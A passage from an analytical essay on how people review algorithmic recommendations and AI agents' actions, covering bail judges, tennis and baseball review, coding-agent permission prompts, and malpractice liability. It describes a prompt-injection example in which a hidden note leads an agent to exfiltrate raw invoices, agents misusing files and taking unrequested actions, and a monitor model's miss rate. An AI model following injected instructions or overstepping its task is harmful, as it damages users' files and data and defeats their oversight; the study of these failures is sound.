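| Moderate and high risk | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the gap was about 80% as large before the law as after it. Albright infers that judges already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. At the other boundary, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Some of that growth may come from judges newly using the risk level, so she attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points to the recommendation itself. This is an increase of 30% to 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the boundary whom judges released without money bail.

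The range of 4.6 to 6.2 points understates the uncertainty, because the 80% figure is itself an estimate and the data cover less than three months before the law, Kentucky having changed its scoring method that March. A simpler comparison shows a change in the same direction. Some defendants faced only a minor charge and had none of the risk factors on the checklist. Judges could hardly have needed a risk level to see that these people were safe to release, yet the share they released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, from 66%.

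### Cover and its rivals

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. The public can blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, while a needless detention, like other wrongful refusals, is hard to expose. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a decision-maker loses more from a mistake that goes against a recommendation, predicts the same effect.

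Evidence from several sources suggests that judges think about blame. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges became harsher after a local defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressures.

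A change in the kind of defendant reaching the judges could also have raised the share released without money bail. Under the Kentucky law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of cases. Albright therefore excluded the offences affected by the citation rule.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. The recommendation came from a statute, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not anyone would blame them. They may also have learned from it how much risk the state was willing to accept, which is information about policy, not about the defendant. Or they may have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it, although a reason took only a few words. Each of these would lead judges to release more people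 without money bail, just as cover would. The New York judges' remarks don't settle the matter, because a judge who says that the law requires a release may believe that it does.

Albright's wording has become more cautious. In an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright wrote that the results were consistent with recommendations giving judges "reputational cover", and in the 2025 version referred to reduced liability. The latest abstract says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which fits the evidence better. A stronger test would compare judges about to face an election with judges about to retire. If cover matters most, those facing election should respond more to a recommendation, whereas respect for the law alone gives no reason to expect a difference.

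Even mistaken recommendations seem to influence judges. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, and Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that these errors affected the sentences judges imposed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences but discounted those that were too harsh. Judges may have accepted the lenient errors because the recommendation gave them cover for leniency towards a violent offender, the choice most likely to need defending.

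### Judges who went their own way

After the law, Kentucky judges still demanded money from roughly half of the defendants for whom it recommended otherwise. A brief by the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many low-risk offenders were behind bars. It also reports that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

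A large increase in release without money bail may barely change the number of people in jail, because some of those defendants would have posted bail and gone home anyway. The people affected may therefore gain much less than the number of approvals suggests.

Overriding a recommendation can improve a decision or make it worse, depending on what the official knows. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. This looks like the opposite of the Allegheny result, where workers overrode wrong labels more often than right ones.

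The two studies used different tests, however. Angelova and colleagues judged overrides by how well they served to release people without increasing misconduct. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have displayed without the fault. A worker could do well by agreeing with the repaired tool, even when it was wrong about the family. So the hotline workers may be no better than the judges at spotting the errors the software makes when it works properly.

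### Tennis officials and the camera

Researchers who study bail or child welfare seldom know which decisions were right. In tennis, the right decision is unusually clear because a ball lands either in or out. The Hawk-Eye system uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres.

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began to let players challenge an official's call. After a challenge, a large screen showed Hawk-Eye's reconstruction of the bounce, and a wrong call was publicly reversed.

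Players had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. Officials made each call without seeing the system's answer, so they couldn't copy it and could only change how they made calls that it might overturn.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces for television at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, so the researchers could check officials' calls in both periods against the same standard. They used records of challenges to work out what officials had first called, and checked this method against video.

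Calling a ball in resembles an approval because it lets play continue. A mistaken "in" call is therefore a miss, and a mistaken "out" call is a false alarm. Under review, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. Mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it.

These changes suggest that officials lowered their threshold for calling a close ball in. They called 42.8% of all close balls in before review and 49.0% under it. If about as many of those balls landed in as out, the d′ estimated from these shares was about 0.9 before review and 0.8 under it, a difference that could be chance. Officials were apparently no better at seeing where the balls landed under review.

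The separate estimates for each side of the line are uncertain. The rise in mistaken "in" calls is not quite significant under a stricter statistical test, and the fall in mistaken "out" calls could easily be due to chance. Almog and colleagues found stronger evidence when they compared the change just outside the line with the average change up to 40 millimetres inside it. The difference was 14.5 points and statistically significant, but it shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant when they looked only at tournaments with matches from both periods.

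### Why one reversal is worse than the other

If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the reversal normally decides the point. A mistaken "out" call causes more trouble because it stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye shows the ball was in, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which means judging whether the other player could have returned the ball. The players can dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues think officials called more close balls in to avoid this further dispute.

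The reversal rates support this view. Among balls within 100 millimetres of the line, challenges corrected about 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted to be overturned less often would have had reason to call more balls out. The officials instead shifted towards calling balls in, as they would if they cared more about how unpleasant a reversal was than about how often it happened.

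Learning could also explain the change. Before review, officials called too many close balls out. Among balls within 100 millimetres of the line, they made 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls per 100. Under review, the rates were 6.3 and 6.2. Officials who had seen many of their "out" calls reversed might have learned to call fewer balls out, even if they didn't fear an argument. Almog and colleagues accept that their data can't separate learning from embarrassment or the wish to avoid a dispute.

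After Hawk-Eye reversed an "in" or "out" call, officials made that same call less often on close balls later in the match. The change was larger after a reversed "out" call, which fits the idea that officials particularly disliked wrongly calling a ball out.

Some of this pattern may be a by-product of the method. Matches averaged only about five balls within 20 millimetres of the line, and the analysis compares each call with the others in its match. An early mistaken "out" call lowers the match's average share of "in" calls, so later calls can look generous even if the officials haven't changed. Almog and colleagues partly address this by comparing reversed calls with challenged calls that Hawk-Eye upheld. Reversals were still followed by larger shifts, although players did not challenge calls at random.

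The consequences for officials were mostly social. A leading official told the researchers that the authorities hadn't instructed anyone to call more balls in, and officials' evaluations did not include Hawk-Eye results for the first couple of years. Television had already exposed some mistakes, but review corrected mistakes immediately, in front of the players and the crowd. In Almog's earlier experiments, people also changed how they used AI advice when others could observe them.

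Almog and colleagues also compared early rounds with matches from the quarter-finals onwards, where more was at stake. The shift towards "in" calls appeared stronger in the early rounds. But organisers tend to assign better officials to the later matches, so this isn't good evidence that higher stakes reduce the shift.

### Whether review made officials careless

Almog and colleagues found no overall sign that tennis officials tried less when they knew a machine would catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, officials' error rate before any correction was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate fell by 2.3 points on shots other than serves, though this result is also uncertain. These shots are slower than serves, so extra attention may help more. For serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the error rate before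 correction rose by 7.3 points.

Hawk-Eye left about 9.0 errors per 100 calls within 100 millimetres of the line. It would have left 10.2 if officials had gone on making the same mistakes, but they made fewer errors in their initial calls. If both types of error do equal harm, an organisation that expected its staff's mistakes to stay the same would therefore have underestimated the value of the review system.

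That conclusion reverses if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a mistaken "out" call, because officials made more mistaken "in" calls. The difference in harm may not matter much in tennis, but approving flawed work can easily do more than four times the harm of refusing sound work. If having a refusal overturned causes reviewers more trouble than having an approval overturned, automated review could lead them to approve more flawed work, and the system would have to catch enough of it to offset the increase.

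### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a zone above home plate and a ball otherwise. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final decision. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,447 challenges from the first five months of the season, of which 53.6% succeeded. It compared umpires' calls in 2026 with those from the previous 11 seasons, using more than four million pitches in all.

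Umpires' calls moved closer to the automated zone than expected from the earlier trend, but how consistently umpires applied their own boundary mostly continued its existing trend. This again looks more like a change in threshold than in sensitivity. After the system overturned a call, umpires briefly adjusted their decisions on similar pitches, but the adjustment didn't consistently last into the next game.

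The league also changed the definition of the zone in 2026. The rulebook had based its height on the batter's stance, while the automated system uses fixed percentages of the batter's standing height. Umpires may have moved their boundary to follow the new definition, perhaps even without challenges. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same fixed zone to make the seasons comparable, but this can't show whether umpires were responding to the challenges or to the new definition. The brief adjustments after overturned calls are better evidence of a response to review, because the definition stayed the same throughout the season.

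Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught*, another study of the same season, in which Michopoulos and colleagues found that umpires can shift their threshold during a game when one kind of call faces more pressure from challenges than the other. If so, people who can challenge a reviewer's decisions can influence those decisions as well as correct them. Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged, according to Lee and colleagues, so umpires learned about only some of their mistakes.

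### Evidence, truth and blame

The hotline workers, judges and tennis officials differed in what they could check for themselves and in which mistakes were likely to cause them trouble.

| Officials | Does anyone learn the right answer? | Independent evidence | Error most likely to bring blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers | Partly, because investigators learn more about the families they visit than about closed cases | The call and the county's records | Probably closing a case in which a child later comes to harm, though De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't study blame |
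| Bail judges | Partly, because released defendants may reoffend or miss court, while detained ones can't show what they would have done | A short account of the defendant and the alleged offence | Releasing someone who then commits a crime |
| Tennis officials | Yes, to within a few millimetres | Their own view of the bounce | Calling a good ball out, because it can lead to a second dispute |

The hotline workers were best able to catch a computer's mistake, because the fault had corrupted the score but left the records intact. Kentucky judges heard much of the same criminal history that went into the risk score, so they had less separate information to check it against. Tennis officials see a fast ball only briefly, and embarrassment can't give them a second look. Blame seems to have influenced decisions in tennis and possibly in Kentucky, but neither study showed that officials became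 better at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones.

Bail judges are also less exposed to blame when they refuse release, while tennis officials under review are less exposed when they let play continue. Kentucky's judges approved more releases once the law relieved them of some of the responsibility. Both groups could change their threshold freely, because there was no limit on how many defendants a judge released or how many balls an official called in. The hotline workers could not, because the county had the capacity for only a limited number of investigations. When the mandatory label led them to investigate more high-risk families, they had to close more of the other cases.

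## How people approve the actions and work of AI agents

Hotline workers, bail judges and tennis officials make decisions that mostly affect other people, whereas someone who approves an AI agent's command often risks their own files, though their employer or its customers may also be harmed. Many of the people approving these commands are software developers using coding agents, which write programs, run commands and change files on the developer's computer.

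People approve particular actions while an AI agent works and the result when it finishes. The agent may pause to ask permission for an action, such as deleting a folder or sending a file. Someone later reviews the result, which in a software company is usually a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues check before it joins the shared code. Careful review of the result can't make up for careless permissions, because an agent that copies a password to a public website while fixing a bug may still deliver correct code.

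### What a permission prompt leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158, the agent had done confirmed harm. The others described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet led to harm. Zhong and colleagues linked 80 reports to users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 to prompts that gave users too little information to judge. The categories overlap, and most reports also involved a mistake by the AI model or a failure in the software that runs it.

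A prompt typically shows the command but not its effects. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the computer run whatever code the file contains. The damage can also be at least partly permanent, as it was in 40% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell whether the victim could recover.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can't spot the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

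Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The d′ column is calculated from the two columns before it, as in the earlier tables.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
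| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have made the volunteers better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and somewhat more willing to refuse. It is unclear whether reorganising the same facts helped, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. None of the volunteers had anything to lose, so higher stakes did not cause the fall in misses.

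The better prompts took about twice as long to judge as the short description. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day would spend about 54 minutes on them with the short description and about an hour and 50 minutes with the last design. Volunteers who judge 12 requests in one sitting may accept the extra time, but a developer with a deadline may not.

### Approval rates and miss rates

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it.

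The invented users below each approve 970 of 1,000 requests.

| User | Dangerous requests received | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests refused | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Goran | 10 | 1 | 21 | 10% |
| Hana | 10 | 10 | 30 | 100% |

All three approve 97% of requests, although Farah catches every dangerous request and Hana catches none. An observer can't tell justified trust from neglect without knowing which requests were dangerous. A rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become careless or the agent may have started making fewer bad requests.

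The approval rate also leaves out every action that users have stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic directly measured how often people miss a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

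This is much better evidence of neglect than the approval rate, but it has gaps. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how they reached 50 prompts, and those who got that far may have been the fastest clickers from the start. It also doesn't report how many safe commands testers refused. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands too, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all.

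Anthropic ran the test to support a change to its product. In "auto mode", a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, so users see far fewer prompts. This check blocked 89% of the commands planted in the test. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In a comment also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

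Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the kinds of sessions flagged may differ between modes, so manual approval may not have caused the difference.

An employer could test its developers by planting commands in their work, as the EDPS recommends for other kinds of review, but it would need many of them. If developers refused three of 20 planted commands, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. If they refused 30 of 200, the range would narrow to about 10% to 21%. If only one request in 100 contained a planted command, it would take 20,000 requests to include 200 of them.

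### What changes with experience

Users more often let an agent act without asking for approval as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

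Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The figures fit that conclusion, but interruptions would probably rise even if users were no more vigilant, because someone who has switched off the prompts can only step in by interrupting. Most of the interruptions may have had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). An interruption may also come too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

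Zhong and colleagues linked 80 of the 290 reports (28%) to automatic approval, which is no more than might be expected if users switch off approval in 20% to 40% of sessions. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover many products and may not mention the approval settings. But a count of accidents can't show that automatic approval is more dangerous without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

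### Rules written in advance

Users can decide beforehand what an agent may do, rather than answer every permission prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, travel bookings and purchases. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

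One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent, including writing rules |
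|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model, then the user | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They let through 60% of overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who judged every action, mainly because they seldom used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is not fully random, because Yan recruited some extra participants for this group alone.

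The AI model's results give the least support to the hope that fewer prompts will make people more careful. The model passed ten of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven overreaching ones, so 70% of the prompts that users saw were for actions they hadn't asked for. Users approved 46% of those actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to judge all 18. A system that blocked the ten actions instead of asking users about them would have stopped all seven overreaching ones.

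Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant wanted it, and a participant might have been glad to get a lounge pass.

### Reviewing the finished work

Developers who review an agent's code closely do not necessarily review its actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

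The 61% includes anyone who often approved at least one kind of action without close review, so it makes carelessness look more general than it was. The share of all respondents who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were also less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. Careful habits in checking code therefore carried over to approving actions to some extent, though the survey relies on developers' own accounts.

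People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they review its code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused an automated check to fail. When the code passed the checks despite a hidden defect, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Many had checked the code, but too generally to expose the defect.

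In companies, agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer. Ten months later, the company was close to that goal, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools came to review more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

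The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so this may not be the rubber-stamping it looks like. The code may have been good enough to need no comment, or the automated tools may have caught the problems first. But reversals reflect only the flaws that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing. With twice as many changes, an unchanged rate also means about twice as many reversals.

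*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing code written by people.

### Whether people check costly actions more closely

Most practitioners say they check an agent's riskier requests more carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Over half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. Practitioners also considered whether they could undo the damage, and one interviewee relied on backups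 and saved versions to recover from mistakes. Under the effort model, it is reasonable to check less when a mistake is easy to reverse.

A third of the same people said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, imagining a task due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything." People in 12 interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly said they checked important work more but put finishing first when they were rushed.

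Evidence of what people actually do is less reassuring. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. So they distinguished a harmless action from an embarrassing one. But 12 approved permanently deleting an old work document, the same number that approved buying $12 of travel insurance. The document was imaginary, which may be why losing it didn't worry them more than a small purchase.

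People also don't reliably check more closely when the stakes for others are higher. Wu and colleagues found that developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unchecked approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. These developers may have had other safeguards or used agents more heavily, and the survey didn't measure whether they missed dangerous requests more often. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers accounted for how often and how long they had used agents.

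Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to read than a command, though not necessarily more dangerous, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. People may therefore push back most where they can easily form an opinion, even when a mistake would do more harm elsewhere.

Workload probably reduces any extra care people take over dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test, the rate at which testers caught plainly dangerous commands fell by about two thirds between the start of a session and the later prompts, although the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people facing real danger check much more carefully than the testers did, and the test can't show whether they do.

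An employer could test whether developers take more care over irreversible commands, and whether they still do late in a session, by planting commands in the developers' own projects and intercepting them before they ran. Suppose it planted 200 commands with irreversible effects and 200 that were easy to undo, and randomly placed half of each kind among the first ten prompts of a session and half after the 50th. If developers refused 60 of the 100 early irreversible commands and 30 of the 100 early reversible ones, they would be taking more care over the irreversible ones. If they refused only 20 and 18 of the later commands, workload would have almost erased that difference. If they refused 50 and 10, tired developers would have saved their attention for the irreversible commands. The employer would also have to count how many legitimate deletions developers refused.

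## Blame, liability and pressure from above: mock juries and case reports

Testers in Anthropic's experiment lost nothing when they approved dangerous commands. A radiologist who overlooks a brain bleed may face a lawsuit, and a reviewer who works too slowly may lose their job. Whether such threats make people check more carefully depends on what juries and managers blame them for. Researchers have studied juries by asking members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. Evidence about managers comes mostly from court records, official inquiries and journalism.

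### What mock jurors hold against a doctor

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

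In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults and extended it to German adults and doctors. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions carry more weight there than the public's. Higher ratings in the table mean participants thought the decision more reasonable.

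| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | High dose, as the AI advised | High dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, later sample | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but its other figures show what it should be.)

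In 2020, the AI's support raised the rating of either dose by about 1.2 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.7. A doctor whom the AI advised to give the standard dose was therefore rated much higher for accepting the advice (5.77) than for refusing it (3.87). When the AI advised the high dose, accepting was still rated slightly higher (5.09 against 4.55), even though refusing meant giving the treatment that most colleagues would give. In the later samples, accepting or refusing advice to give the high dose made no meaningful difference to the rating. Overruling the AI in favour of standard care gave the doctor no clear protection in any of the four groups.

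Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. But among Americans, the advantage of having the AI's support fell from 1.2 points in the first survey to 0.4 in the later one. This may not reflect a change in public opinion, because the question was worded differently in the later survey and nearly half of its American participants were excluded, compared with a third in the first. Most of the later survey's exclusions followed rules set in advance.

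Reading a scan is more like looking for a hidden flaw than choosing a dose is. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI system had found the problem or had missed it too.

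Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 people that used only the brain bleed case, which the AI always flagged. In half the versions, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the others, both before and after. The patient in the story then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

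The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the rule for the best approval threshold to these findings. The calculation assumes that losing a lawsuit is 20 times as bad for the radiologist as ordering a needless test, that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and that the radiologist's chance of losing equals the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist.

| What the mock jurors heard | Share against the radiologist | Chance of a bleed at which another test becomes the safer choice for the radiologist |
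|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 8% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% | 9% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% | 13% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% | 6% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist had looked before and after the flag (follow-up) | 53% | 9% |

Suppose a radiologist has studied a scan, taken the AI's opinion into account, and puts the chance of a bleed at 7%. The safer choice for the radiologist is to order another test if the AI flagged the scan, and to clear the scan if the AI cleared it. The patient's risk is the same in both cases, so only the radiologist's legal risk explains the difference. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this effect.

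A real trial could make the difference larger, because jurors deliberate as a group. Suppose juries of 12 were drawn at random from the participants, and the side that started with more votes always won. The radiologist would lose about 95% of the time if the AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist would lose 39% of the time, and another 23% of juries would start out tied. But real jurors would also hear expert witnesses for both sides, which might make the difference smaller.

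### What a second look is worth

In the follow-up experiment, mock jurors found the radiologist who looked twice at fault far less often than the one who looked once, although both made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury. The jurors seem to have judged the process as well as the result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that they may have seen the single look as passive deference to the AI, which would be strange, since that radiologist had overruled it.

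Looking at a scan before seeing the AI's opinion could help a radiologist form an independent view. But neither experiment measured how many bleeds radiologists find, and a hospital could record that a radiologist looked twice even if both looks were hurried. Jurors who reward the procedure might then protect hospitals that adopted it without improving anyone's judgment.

Bernstein thinks jurors give the AI's findings so much weight because people imagine that AI is always right, and that learning its error rate corrects this. His explanation fits cases where the radiologist contradicted the AI, but it fits less well where both missed the bleed. In those cases, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist fell from a half to a third when they were told the error rate. If that rate was low, jurors may have concluded that it was reasonable to trust the AI's all-clear.

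These experiments measure what jurors would punish, which doctors may not know or respond to. But doctors do worry about being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* puts the average payment in recent radiology cases at $344,197.

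### Refusing in order to avoid blame

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order a test, or turn away a patient, to protect themselves from a lawsuit. A reviewer does the equivalent when they send back work they would have approved if they had considered only the people affected. Grayson Baird, who co-authored both radiology experiments, argues in Penn State's account that radiologists face strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then experience the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

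In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians*, Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become very expensive. Ninety-three percent said they practised defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had ordered an unnecessary scan. Forty-two percent of all respondents had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. The survey may exaggerate how common defensive medicine is, because the doctors wanted legislators to limit lawsuits and so had a reason to blame lawsuits for waste.

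Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied how the right to sue affects treatment in the American military's health system. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligence, but family members treated there could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When military hospitals closed, some active-duty patients had to move to civilian hospitals and so gained the right to sue. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

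Frakes and Gruber's study provides some of the most direct evidence on how professionals behave when someone they might harm can hold them liable. It suggests that the threat of a lawsuit made doctors provide more care without making patients healthier. Frakes and Gruber describe the evidence as suggestive, and they could not have detected harm that was too rare or too slow to appear in their data. Doctors who could be sued may also have prevented a few disasters that can't be seen in the average outcomes.

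A defensive motive doesn't make a decision wrong. If missing a bleed is 100 times as bad for the patient as a needless scan, the patient should have another scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 1%. A radiologist who fears blame but orders the scan only when the chance is above 6% is still not cautious enough. If the possible problem is minor and the follow-up is an operation, the same fear could lead the doctor to harm the patient.

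### Responsible without being in control

Refusing approval protects a reviewer only if the reviewer has the power to refuse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. She compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, except that blaming these workers protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

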